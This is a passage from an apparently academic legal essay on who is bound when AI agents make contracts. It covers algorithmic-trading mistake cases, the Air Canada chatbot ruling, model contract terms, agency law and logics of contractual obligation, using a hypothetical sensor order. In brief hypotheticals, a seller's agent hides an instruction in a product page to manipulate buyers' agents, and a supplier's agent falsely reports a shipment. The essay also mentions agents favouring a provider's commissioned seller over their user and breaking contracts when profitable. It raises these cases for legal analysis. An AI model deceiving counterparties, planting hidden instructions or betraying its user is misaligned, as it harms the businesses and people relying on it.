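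The trial court had considered only what the programmer was thinking while writing the software. The Court of Appeal extended that period until the contract was formed, according to *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, by the Singapore firm WongPartnership. *Algorithmic contracts* says this left two ways to prove unilateral mistake. One is to show that the programmer foresaw, or had reason to foresee, that someone would trade by mistake, and designed the program to exploit it. The other is to show that the programmer or user later learned of a likely mistake and let the program keep running to profit from it. The majority found that B2C2 had contemplated nothing of the kind, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them.

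Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have allowed a court to set aside a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found the mistake obvious. On this approach, it doesn't matter that no one was watching the trades, or what the programmer had in mind beforehand. A human trader would have questioned a price 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 should not be better off for having replaced that trader with a program.

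The majority's rule makes trades more final, which is valuable on an exchange because reversing one trade can disrupt many others. The rule also suited B2C2's program, whose author had chosen the fallback price, but it suits a language-model agent much less well because nobody chose the price in advance. A court could look instead at what the person who wrote the agent's instructions was thinking, but that person may never have thought about prices at all. The company could then keep almost any windfall as long as its staff never looked at the agent's trades.

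The judges tied their reasoning to deterministic programs, so a later court could find that it doesn't apply to an AI agent. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which a system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation could show its user's state of mind, but eventually left the matter to judges. Article 8 refers to what a party "could reasonably be expected to have known", which seems closer to Lord Mance's test than to the majority's.

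### A promise that the airline had not made

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline tried to disown what its website chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply within 90 days for the reduced bereavement fare. According to the law firm Lerners, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction retroactively, but Moffatt did not read it. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

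The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and it made no difference to him whether a customer got information from it or from an ordinary page.

The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, a tort, rather than breach of contract, though people often cite it as showing that companies must honour their chatbots' promises. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", according to Thompson (2024). Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, essentially the difference between the two fares.

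Moffatt received about what he would have got if the tribunal had enforced the chatbot's statement as a promise, but the legal basis could matter in another case. A company that breaks a contract is usually liable even if it was careful. Under the reasoning in Moffatt, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might owe nothing for a rare false statement. A customer who had read the linked page, and so did not rely on the chatbot, would also have a much weaker claim.

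This decision is a weak basis for broader conclusions. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Soon afterwards, Hedley wrote to a mailing list for academic lawyers, calling it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. In July 2026, PYMNTS still described it as the moment when companies' legal exposure for chatbots "crystallized".

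### Settling the question by contract

Two businesses that expect their agents to deal with each other can settle by contract who is bound, without waiting for courts or legislatures. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) wrote *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* for a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved. Two companies could include the terms in a framework contract, or a marketplace could include them in its rules for all users.

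Under the draft, each party bears the legal effects of what its own agent does. Neither may challenge a deal solely because no human supervised it. The companies then choose what counts as an "unexpected outcome". It can be an action outside the limits set in their contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from the settings the agent's user chose. Finally, they choose what happens after such an outcome:

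| Option | What the agent's user must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The action does not bind the user |
| B | Object promptly that the action was not reasonably to be expected | Both sides review the action and may agree that it does not bind the user |
| C | Promptly reject or accept the action | The user can escape the deal or keep it |
| D | Promptly reject the action | The user escapes, but a user who doesn't give prompt notice has to honour the deal |

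Option B gives the user little protection, since the other side can disagree. Option C could give the user too much, because if sensor prices move during the time that still counts as "prompt", the user can keep the deal if it has become profitable and reject it if it hasn't. Option D limits this a little, because a user who waits too long has to carry out the deal.

Options A, C and D also differ from Article 8 in what they require of the other party. Suppose the framework contract allows prices from €15 to €30, and the distributor's agent sells at €14. Under Option A, with the contract's limits as the definition, the distributor can refuse to deliver without showing that the retailer realised anything was wrong, even if the retailer honestly took €14 for a discount. Article 8 would protect the retailer, but it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. The retailer gives up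 that protection under Option A, but both companies get a fairly clear test that their software can check before a deal closes.

The draft also lets the companies list the AI agents they may use. Under one version, a company that uses an unlisted agent is responsible for everything the agent does, must compensate the other side for resulting losses and can't use an unexpected outcome as a defense. However, these terms apply only to companies that have agreed to them, so a framework contract between the retailer and the distributor would not apply to supplier F.

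### Manipulation and shared errors

An absurd bargain is easiest to undo when a person has tricked the agent into it. Gilbert + Tobin describe a man who got a US car dealer's chatbot to accept an offer of $1 for a new car and to call the deal legally binding. He could hardly claim to have thought the dealer meant it. He would fail to enforce the deal under the objective theory, under Article 8 and probably under both approaches in Quoine, because he knew of the mistake and set out to exploit it.

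The problem is harder when another AI agent does the tricking. Suppose the distributor's agent hides an instruction in a product page telling buyers' agents that €35 is the normal price, and nobody at the distributor knows. Article 7 makes the hidden instruction the distributor's act, but Article 8 and the doctrine of unilateral mistake both depend on what the distributor itself knew or should have known. A court might reason that a company responsible for its agent's trick can't rely on not having known about it, or that the distributor should have checked what its agent was publishing, but neither argument is certain to succeed. A rule that attributed an agent's information to its user, as well as its actions, would address the problem more directly, but the majority in Quoine declined to attribute information this way for simpler programs.

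Agents also make bad deals even when no one tricks them. Gilbert + Tobin report an experiment in which AI agents shopping for a phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and close to 20% when the budget was in the middle of the range. Under Article 7, the user cannot deny that the purchase was theirs just because the price was unwelcome, though whether the agent had authority to make it, or the user ratified it afterwards, may be a separate question under agency law. The agents also routinely revealed their budgets despite instructions not to, which could help the user. A seller who has learned that the limit is €20,000, and then accepts €22,000, has some reason to know that the user did not expect the purchase.

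Two agents can also interpret the same order differently. Suppose the retailer's agent orders 1,000 "units", meaning single sensors, and the distributor's agent treats a unit as a box of ten. If neither company had reason to notice the difference, Article 8 helps neither. A court would look for the more reasonable reading, using the price and the companies' earlier orders. If both readings were equally reasonable, it might find that there was no contract, as English judges did in *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), in which a buyer and seller of cotton had different ships in mind, both named *Peerless*.

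Alternatively, both agents might make the same mistake, perhaps because they use the same faulty price feed or run on the same model. If both take €200 to be the market price of a sensor, the retailer's agent will buy at that price. Under the majority's reasoning in Quoine, the retailer would probably have to pay, since nobody at the distributor knew about the mistake. Under Lord Mance's test, it could probably escape the contract, because anyone who knew the sensor market would have seen that €200 was ten times too high.

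### Who made the sensor contract?

The sensor order has none of these problems at the start. Its price was normal and its terms were clear. Under section 14 or Article 5, the fact that two programs agreed on the order does not invalidate it, and Article 7 attributes their actions to the retailer and the distributor. The distributor therefore owes the retailer 1,000 sensors. Supplier E owes the distributor 600 and supplier F owes it 400, under separate contracts that their agents made in the same way.

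F may want to disown its agent's false report that F had shipped 400. But Article 7 would attribute the report to F even if nobody there told the agent to lie, because it covers unexpected actions too. Article 8 would help F only if the distributor should have realised that F did not expect the report, and an ordinary shipment notice gives the distributor little reason to suspect that. By the same reasoning, when the distributor's agent passes the report on to the retailer, it becomes the distributor's own statement.

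Under Moffatt, the retailer might also have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because the distributor's agent did not check the report and the retailer relied on it instead of buying replacements while they still cost €20. But a court elsewhere would not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and the two businesses may have agreed to exclude such claims. The contract claim is more straightforward. The retailer can bring it only against the distributor, because the retailer has no contract with F, and the distributor can't defend itself by showing that it ordered and paid for enough sensors.

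## Does the law of agency apply to AI agents and the agents they hire?

Suppose the retailer had told its purchasing agent to pay no more than €20 a sensor, and the agent agreed to €23. If a human buyer had done this, the law of agency would determine whether the retailer owed the extra €3,000 and whether it could recover the money from the buyer. The leading American authorities hold that software cannot be an agent in law, so these rules do not apply directly to an AI agent. Scholars disagree about how much of agency law should still apply by analogy, but whichever view is right, the retailer will usually owe the money.

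### How a human agent binds a principal

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it. This authority covers steps the principal never mentioned. Open Casebook, a free online textbook, gives the example of a car owner who asks someone to repair the brakes. That person doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, and can presumably order the parts, but can't open a laboratory to develop a new kind of brake.

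Apparent authority depends on what the outsider reasonably believes. As Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, the belief must also come from something the principal said or did, so an agent can't create authority just by claiming it. Suppose the retailer has let its buyer order sensors for years at whatever price she could get, and then privately tells her to pay no more than €20. If she then agrees to €23, the distributor can still hold the retailer to that price. The law puts the loss on the retailer because it chose the buyer and could have told the distributor about the limit.

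A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, which binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. DeMott, in *Ratification*, calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory. The retailer might ratify the €23 order by keeping the sensors after learning their price.

If the retailer has to pay €23 because the buyer had apparent authority, it can claim the €3,000 from her for exceeding her actual authority. If she had neither kind of authority and the retailer refuses to ratify, the distributor has no contract with the retailer, but it can generally claim its loss from the buyer because she presented herself as having authority. An AI agent has no money of its own to pay either claim.

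### Why software is not an agent in law

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement as its reporter, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI agent is an "instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys, and that neither of them is its principal in law. Mik (2026) reviews the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and mostly agrees. An agent in law must be a person who consents to the role, owes the principal loyalty and has the assets to cover certain losses. Software meets none of these conditions, however well it works without supervision.

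This position isn't new. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a machine or program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) quotes the Restatement's commentary that a computer is not the principal's agent "because it is not a person".

Samir Chopra and Laurence White have argued the opposite, starting from the rule that a child too young to make a binding contract for herself can still make one as her parent's agent. An agent therefore needs less legal capacity than a principal, and perhaps a program has enough. Seng and Tan reply that the child must still understand enough to consent to the arrangement and to do what it requires.

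Seng and Tan prefer the "instrumentality principle", which treats the software as an extension of its user, so that the AI agent's acts are the user's acts, much as under UNCITRAL's attribution rule. But they base this partly on the claim that the systems of 2021 had no true autonomy, and they leave open what should happen if more humanlike AI arrives. Each new generation of models could therefore weaken their argument. DeMott's argument holds up better because it depends on the AI agent's legal status rather than its abilities.

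### What scholars would borrow from agency law

Scholars who find agency law useful mostly accept this. Kolt (2026) says in *Governing AI Agents* that his analysis does not concern the direct application of agency law to AI agents. Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, and ask how software engineers can avoid them.

One such harm comes from vague instructions. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without saying which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent given the same instruction would have to interpret it as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which should make them ask more often.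 But a retailer that has to answer a question about every order gains little from delegating the orders.

An AI agent can also follow its user's instructions exactly and still serve someone else's interests. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the relationship. Desai and Riedl argue that AI developers have neglected this duty and should include it when they train models to behave well.

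*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, doubts that AI agents can be loyal to their users. It says an agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product on it and the user. The paper argues that an agent cannot be wholly loyal to the user because developers' instructions override users' for safety reasons, and that a wholly loyal agent would carry out illegal orders. This is a good objection to undivided loyalty, but human agents don't have to obey illegal orders either. A narrower duty, such as telling the user about any commission from a seller, would not conflict with safety rules, and Kolt mentions a similar duty to disclose conflicts of interest.

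Agency law is less helpful for getting AI agents to behave, because it relies heavily on pay, supervision and the threat of penalties. Kolt points out that AI agents don't respond to money as people do, and that they often fail through incompetence, which better incentives would not fix. People can't easily supervise an agent that works much faster than they do, and a second AI agent that monitors the first can fail in the same ways.

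Desai and Riedl think ordinary software engineering can enforce some limits on AI agents better than the law enforces them on people. They emphasise application programming interfaces, the fixed channels through which programs send one another requests. For instance, the retailer's ordering system could reject any order above €20 a sensor, whatever the AI agent had decided. That would be more dependable than threatening a human buyer with a lawsuit. This method works for a numerical limit, but much less well for a vague one such as "a sensible price".

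Agency law also protects third parties who deal with an agent. Riedl and Desai note that computer scientists usually model only the agent and its user, and leave these third parties out. Under agency law, a human agent who conceals the principal generally becomes a party to the contract, so the third party can sue the agent. If an AI agent conceals its principal, the third party may have no one to sue until they find out who was using the software.

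DeMott is wary even of borrowing from agency law by analogy, because using its terms selectively could detach them from the detailed rules that give them meaning. The terms could also mislead a customer, who may assume that an AI agent described as "her agent" owes her loyalty. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent for a flight under $300. The AI agent works for the airline, and the traveller is at best the third party.

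### Can the retailer escape the €23 price?

On the instrument view, the retailer itself agreed to pay €23. Its instruction to stop at €20 was private, so it doesn't change what the distributor could reasonably understand. The retailer can avoid this obligation only under the rules on mistake or, where it is in force, Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law. Both depend on what the distributor knew or should have known. A price of €23 is high but not absurd, so the retailer would probably have to pay.

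The table compares this with the result for a human buyer.

| Situation | Human buyer | AI agent as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor had no reason to know of the limit | The retailer owes €23 if the buyer had apparent authority, and can claim the excess from her | The retailer owes €23, and might have a claim against the firm that supplied the software |
| The distributor knew of the limit | The retailer owes nothing unless it ratifies the order | The retailer can probably escape if it proves a mistake |
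| The retailer learns the price and keeps the sensors | It has probably ratified the order | Its case for escaping gets weaker |
| The buyer or AI agent learns something that no one else at the retailer knows | The law usually treats the retailer as knowing it | Unsettled |

The distributor fares much the same in the first two rows, because the doctrines of apparent authority and mistake both protect reasonable reliance. But an outsider who relies on a human agent's authority generally has to prove that authority, whereas a company that wants to escape its own contract has to prove the mistake, so the instrument view is slightly harder on the retailer. Under that view, the retailer also loses its claim against the buyer, which might have been worth little if the buyer were an employee but could be worth a good deal if the buyer were a professional broker with insurance.

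DeMott thinks that apparent authority could still give courts "anchor points for liability" when a company presents an AI tool to the public. Mik disagrees for two reasons. If the AI agent is a tool, its user is already responsible and the doctrine adds nothing. The doctrine also requires the outsider to see two entities, a principal and someone acting for it, and a shopper who uses a bot on Amazon's website probably just sees Amazon. Mik adds that the doctrine would be even harder to apply between two AI agents, because it depends on what the outsider reasonably believed, and there may have been no person on the other side to form a belief.

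Ratification has a similar problem, since it means approving an act "done by another". The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case about text-message advertising in which the court refused to find ratification because the firm that sent the message was not an agent. On the instrument view, the retailer's AI agent isn't "another" at all. Losing ratification matters little, though, because a retailer that wants the deal can simply perform it.

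The last row of the table could matter more. Suppose the distributor's agent had written to the retailer's agent on 1 June that the delivery might fall short, and nobody at the retailer had read the message. If a human buyer had received it instead, the law would normally treat the retailer as having known in time to buy replacements at €20. DeMott says that a similar rule for AI agents could "simplify litigation", but would also treat companies as knowing everything their agents had processed. Mik doubts that we can speak of a model's "knowledge" in this way, since it lies in the numerical weights of a neural network and is hard to extract. A narrower rule could avoid both problems by covering only messages that the AI agent received during the deal, which anyone can read in its log.

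Agency law still applies in full to the people involved with an AI agent. If a warehouse clerk connects a purchasing agent to the retailer's account without permission, the AI agent is the clerk's instrument. Whether its orders bind the retailer depends on the clerk's actual or apparent authority, just as if the clerk had placed them by telephone.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided a related question on 4 August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can enter a user's password-protected Amazon account and shop there as the user directs. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and violated Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud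 and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law.

On 9 March, the trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what users had permitted. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, concluding that Perplexity was probably not accessing Amazon's computers because the user was doing so with Perplexity's software. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

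The court relied on how the Assistant works. It said that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers (excerpt published by the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The court also followed the rule that judges should read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. It was concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using AI agents.

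This decision is narrow. The court interpreted the word "access" in an anti-hacking statute on a preliminary record and, as ComplexDiscovery notes, did not decide anyone's final liability. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. It did not consider who owes payment when an AI agent buys something, although treating the user as the actor fits well with treating the user as the buyer.

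In a footnote to the decision, the court said that Amazon could still regulate users' access through its terms of service, so Amazon might have a contract claim against a customer who sends an AI agent to its site. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, suggests in comments on McCarthy's post that a provider that does more to facilitate its users' actions could itself become the legally relevant actor. An AI agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers and shops for weeks on one instruction would be a harder case than the Assistant.

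### Agents that hire other agents

AI agents also hand work to other agents, and agency law has rules for people who do this. A sub-agent is someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the agent's job for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. As Kolt explains, an agent normally can't appoint a sub-agent. The exceptions are when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents, and when the agent can't reach the principal in an emergency and has to protect the principal's interests.

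These rules would be sensible defaults for AI agents, some of which create further agents to help with a task. Kolt asks whether an AI agent should also be free to hire people, and whether a sub-agent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the human at the top. The second question matters because the human knows less about what is happening with each added level of delegation.

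In law, most of these chains have fewer links than they appear to. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent hires a freight-booking agent that a logistics company runs. The purchasing agent is not an agent in law, so it cannot appoint a sub-agent. The retailer has used software to hire the logistics company. If the purchasing agent starts five copies of itself to compare prices, the copies add no new party.

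However, a company that provides AI agents can be an agent in law. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents send authors' manuscripts to publishers. LitAI is the author's agent. Its AI agents can't be its sub-agents, because a sub-agent must be able to answer personally to the author and must put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. LitAI must therefore take full responsibility for what they do. If LitAI hired a second company to approach foreign publishers, that company could be a sub-agent, and LitAI would normally need the author's consent to appoint it.

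### Why the distributor still owes the sensors

Supplier F is not a sub-agent, because the distributor is not the retailer's agent. The distributor is a seller, so it can buy sensors at €18, sell them at €20 and keep the difference, which is €2,000 on the whole order. In exchange for that profit, it is itself bound to supply the sensors. If it were buying as the retailer's agent, the duty of loyalty would forbid it from secretly keeping the €2,000, but the retailer would normally be the party to the contracts with E and F and would bear the consequences of F's failure.

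The distributor is still bound by that promise if it gives the work to someone else. In American sales law, this rule comes from section 2-210 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. A party may perform through another unless the contract forbids it or the other side has a substantial interest in having the original party do the work. Someone who commissions a portrait from a famous painter has such an interest, but a retailer buying standard sensors probably doesn't. Delegating the work does not relieve the party who promised it of the duty to perform or of liability for a breach. Most legal systems have a similar rule.

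The distributor would be free of its promise only if the retailer clearly agreed to accept F as the debtor instead. Lawyers call this novation, and it closely resembles what Singh calls delegation. If the distributor's agent wrote that "F will ship the last 400" and the retailer's agent replied "Great, thanks", that would normally show only that the retailer didn't mind where the sensors came from. A company might still want to prevent its AI agent from agreeing to replace a debtor, because some models readily let the wrong person cancel a promise.

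The distributor can claim against F for the 300 missing sensors, but that claim may not cover the retailer's claim against the distributor. F's terms might limit its liability to a refund. If F is insolvent, the distributor would lose the €5,400 it paid for sensors that F never sent, and would still be liable to the retailer.

### Liability firebreaks

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind warn that each agent in a long chain may behave like "an unthinking router", passing on any request that doesn't violate its safety rules. The distributor's agent did something like this when it forwarded F's shipment report unchecked. To keep responsibility from fading along the chain, the paper proposes measures including "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must either take on all liability for what happens further down or stop and ask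 for fresh authority.

In the sensor order, the first option already applies under contract law, since the distributor is liable to the retailer for F's failure whether or not its agent considered the matter. A firebreak would be more useful where a contract leaves a gap, for instance because a provider's terms disclaim responsibility for outside agents that its agent hires. The firebreak would also make the distributor's agent consider the risk before placing the order.

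An AI agent can't take on liability itself, so the company behind it has to decide how much its agent may accept on its behalf. That limit is hard to set. For example, if the distributor let its agent place orders of up to €10,000 without asking, the agent would stop at E's order, which cost €10,800 and went well, but go ahead with F's, which cost €7,200 and failed.

Tomašev and colleagues say that firebreaks should be stricter for actions that are hard to undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider. A firebreak before payment would require the distributor's agent to ask someone at the distributor before sending F €7,200 based on F's own report. That person could insist on counting the sensors first.

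## What is still owed after failure or partial performance?

If the distributor has delivered only 700 of the 1,000 sensors by the end of 10 June, it has broken its promise, but that alone doesn't determine whether it must still send the other 300 or how much the retailer must pay for the 700 it received. Computer scientists have written rules that software could use to work out the answers, while courts have developed theirs over centuries of disputes about late, incomplete or poor performance. Both approaches give the same amounts for the sensor order, but they differ when someone has to judge how serious a failure is.

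### Does an obligation outlast its deadline?

Governatori's *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) separates what fulfils an obligation from what happens when the debtor misses the deadline. Like Fornara and Colombetti, he distinguishes duties to do something by a deadline ("achievement obligations") from duties to keep something true for a whole period ("maintenance obligations"). The distributor's duty to deliver by 10 June is an achievement obligation. Governatori calls an achievement obligation "preemptive" if it can be fulfilled early. An extra 300 sensors sent by mistake in May would count towards the June order only if the duty to deliver were preemptive.

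A "perdurant" obligation persists after the debtor misses the deadline, while a "non-perdurant" one ends. Governatori takes an example of the first kind from Australia's 2012 code for telecommunications companies. A company must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone, and within two working days if it comes by email. A company that takes longer has violated the code, but it still has to acknowledge the complaint. Governatori translated the code's section on complaints into 176 formal rules. Of the 90 distinct achievement obligations he found there, he classed only 5 as non-perdurant.

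It is sensible for the duty to answer a complaint to continue past its deadline by default, since customers need an answer however late it is. In trade, late goods may be useless to the buyer, so contract law mostly lets the buyer decide whether the seller must still deliver. The main international rules are in the United Nations (1980) *Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods*, which applies to many sales between businesses in different member countries unless they exclude it. According to the text on UNILEX, a database of international contract law, a buyer can go on demanding goods after the deadline. The buyer can also set a reasonable extra period and, if the seller misses that too, end the contract for the missing goods. After that, the buyer can no longer demand them.

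Daskalopulu, in *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes*, reaches a similar view by modelling a contract as a series of states. Her example is a pizza that the seller promises to deliver within half an hour or sell for £1 less. In her simplest version, failing to deliver the pizza creates a duty to pay damages. She says it would be more accurate to give the customer a power, which the customer may never use, to create that duty. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, assume that an obligation stays in force until some action explicitly stops it. This would fit sales law fairly well if the buyer's choice counted as such an action. An AI agent's record of its promises would then need a status for broken obligations that the creditor has not yet decided about.

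### Duties that begin with a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only if someone has broken another obligation. Examples are the duty to pay a fine for an overdue library book and the distributor's duty to cover the extra cost of replacement sensors. Commercial contracts contain many of them. Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of "ought", handles them badly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* shows with a broken promise. Here O means "it ought to be that", k means that you keep your promise to help a friend on Friday, and a means that you apologise on Saturday.

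| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| You ought to keep your promise | O(k) |
| It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise | O(k → ¬a) |
| If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise | ¬k → O(a) |
| You don't keep it | ¬k |

Standard deontic logic makes these four sentences contradictory, even though they seem compatible. O(k) and O(k → ¬a) together imply O(¬a), so you ought not to apologise. The other two sentences imply O(a), so you ought to. These conclusions conflict with the logic's axiom that nobody ought both to do something and not to do it.

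Dropping the axiom doesn't help much, because the conflicting duties remain, and in this family of logics a single conflict implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting the third line as O(¬k → a) removes the contradiction, but O(k) already implies the new line, whatever a stands for. With this rewriting, the duty to deliver sensors implies that if the distributor fails to deliver them, it ought to burn down its warehouse.

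José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, you ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that the two obligations may differ only in when they apply. Daskalopulu reports a consensus that contrary-to-duty obligations cause no trouble once a logic includes time. For the sensor order, this means that until 10 June the distributor ought to deliver on time, and afterwards it ought to make up for its failure to do so.

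Time does not resolve every case for an AI agent, though. Suppose the distributor's agent learns on 1 June that it will be 300 sensors short. It still has a duty to deliver on time, but it should already be preparing for the breach by warning the retailer. Developers could test an agent by putting it in such a situation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a simple version of this test in a simulated world, where an agent ought to reach a checkpoint. The researchers forced it off course, then verified that it had acquired a new duty to return to the start and try again.

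*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires the obligations it derives from such rules to be consistent with the known facts. This requirement seems to suit duties that end when breached better than duties that persist. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, found contrary-to-duty obligations in the EU's AI Act. For example, providers of high-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements, and a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't meet them must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Carmo and Jones's logic represented selected examples without contradiction, and automated theorem provers could reason with them.

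Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, points out that many of these duties depend on a breach, not just an event. In his example, an invented privacy law forbids collecting personal data without a court order, but excuses an illegal collector who destroys the data before looking at it. If we wrote this as "anyone who collects data must destroy it", investigators with a court order would have to destroy their evidence. The same mistake is easy to make in a contract between AI agents. Suppose the distributor must pay extra costs "if fewer than 1,000 sensors arrive". If the retailer agrees on 5 June to take only 700, a program following the clause literally could still charge the distributor for the other 300.

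### The sensor order as a chain

Governatori calls a duty that makes up for a breach a compensation. Let Comp(o) be the set of duties that come into force when someone breaks obligation o. He defines compensation as follows:

A debtor that breaks an obligation may owe other duties as compensation. The broken obligation is compensated if the debtor violates none of these duties, or if each one it does violate is itself compensated.

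The definition is recursive because a compensating duty can have its own compensation. Governatori writes these duties as an ordered chain using the symbol ⊗, which we can read as "failing which". The telecommunications code, for instance, requires companies to resolve complaints fairly and to escalate them internally if the customer asks. He gives this as an example of a less ideal alternative, which would make the chain:

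resolve the complaint fairly ⊗ escalate it

I find this reading debatable, because the code lists the two requirements side by side and the customer's request triggers the escalation. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (Lam and Hashmi, 2017) gives a clearer case, a sample contract that requires the supplier to replace damaged goods within three working days of the purchaser's notice. If the supplier doesn't, it must give a refund and pay a $1,000 penalty.

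The sensor order has three steps:

deliver 1,000 sensors by 10 June ⊗ deliver the missing units by 17 June at 5% off ⊗ pay the retailer's extra cost of buying them elsewhere

The chain has two main branches once the distributor has missed 10 June:

| | The missing 300 arrive by 17 June | They never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 700 sensors on time, at €20 | €14,000 | €14,000 |
| 300 late sensors, at €19 | €5,700 | – |
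| Extra cost of 300 sensors at €26 instead of €20 | – | −€1,800 |
| Retailer pays the distributor | €19,700 | €12,200 |

If the sensors never arrive, the retailer also pays €7,800 for replacements. Its total is then €20,000, the same amount it had agreed to pay for 1,000 sensors. If they arrive late, it waits up to a week and saves €300.

When only some of the missing sensors arrive by 17 June, we can apply the terms to each unit. If n of them arrive, the retailer pays the distributor

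14,000 + 19n − 6(300 − n) = 12,200 + 25n euros.

The distributor is therefore €25 better off for each late sensor it delivers. But if it too pays €26 for a replacement, it loses €1 on each sensor. A profit-maximising agent would then skip the second step and go straight to the third, saving the distributor €300. The chain puts late delivery ahead of payment, but its prices give the distributor a reason to choose payment. Whoever writes such terms needs to check the incentives at each step, especially since the models that Sajja and colleagues tested often broke contracts when doing so was profitable.

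### Does a compensated breach count as compliance?

Governatori calls a course of events weakly compliant if the debtor has compensated for every violation, and strongly compliant if there were no violations. If the distributor pays the €1,800, it has compensated for missing 17 June, and therefore also for missing 10 June. Governatori also offers a stricter definition without the recursive clause. Under that definition, the €1,800 compensates for missing 17 June but not 10 June, so the distributor isn't even weakly compliant.

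The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't keep it. On that view, weak compliance is all that anyone owes. That view fits a contract that lets the seller choose between delivering goods and paying a sum. It fits less well with Governatori's example of a restaurant that has permission to sell alcohol but must display its licence or pay a fine. Most of us would say that the restaurant ought to display the licence, and that the fine is there to make it do so.

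Contract law generally treats a failure to deliver as a breach even if the seller compensates the buyer in full. This matters when other rights depend on performance. For example, the invented privacy law lets anyone who is permitted to collect personal data collect medical data too. Someone who collects both illegally and then destroys the personal data has compensated for collecting it, but collecting the medical data was still a violation because they never had permission to collect the personal data. Similarly, if a framework contract promises more orders to sellers that deliver on time, the distributor cannot claim those orders by paying €1,800 instead.

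A company that monitors its AI agents should probably record both weak compliance, to know whether it still owes anything, and strong compliance, to know whether its customers are getting what they ordered. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) separates repair from punishment, so that a person who drops litter might first have to pick it up, and pay a fine only if they don't do so in time. It also gives each violation its own time label, so that a seller that misses three weekly deliveries has three breaches to repair instead of one.

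### When is partial performance good enough?

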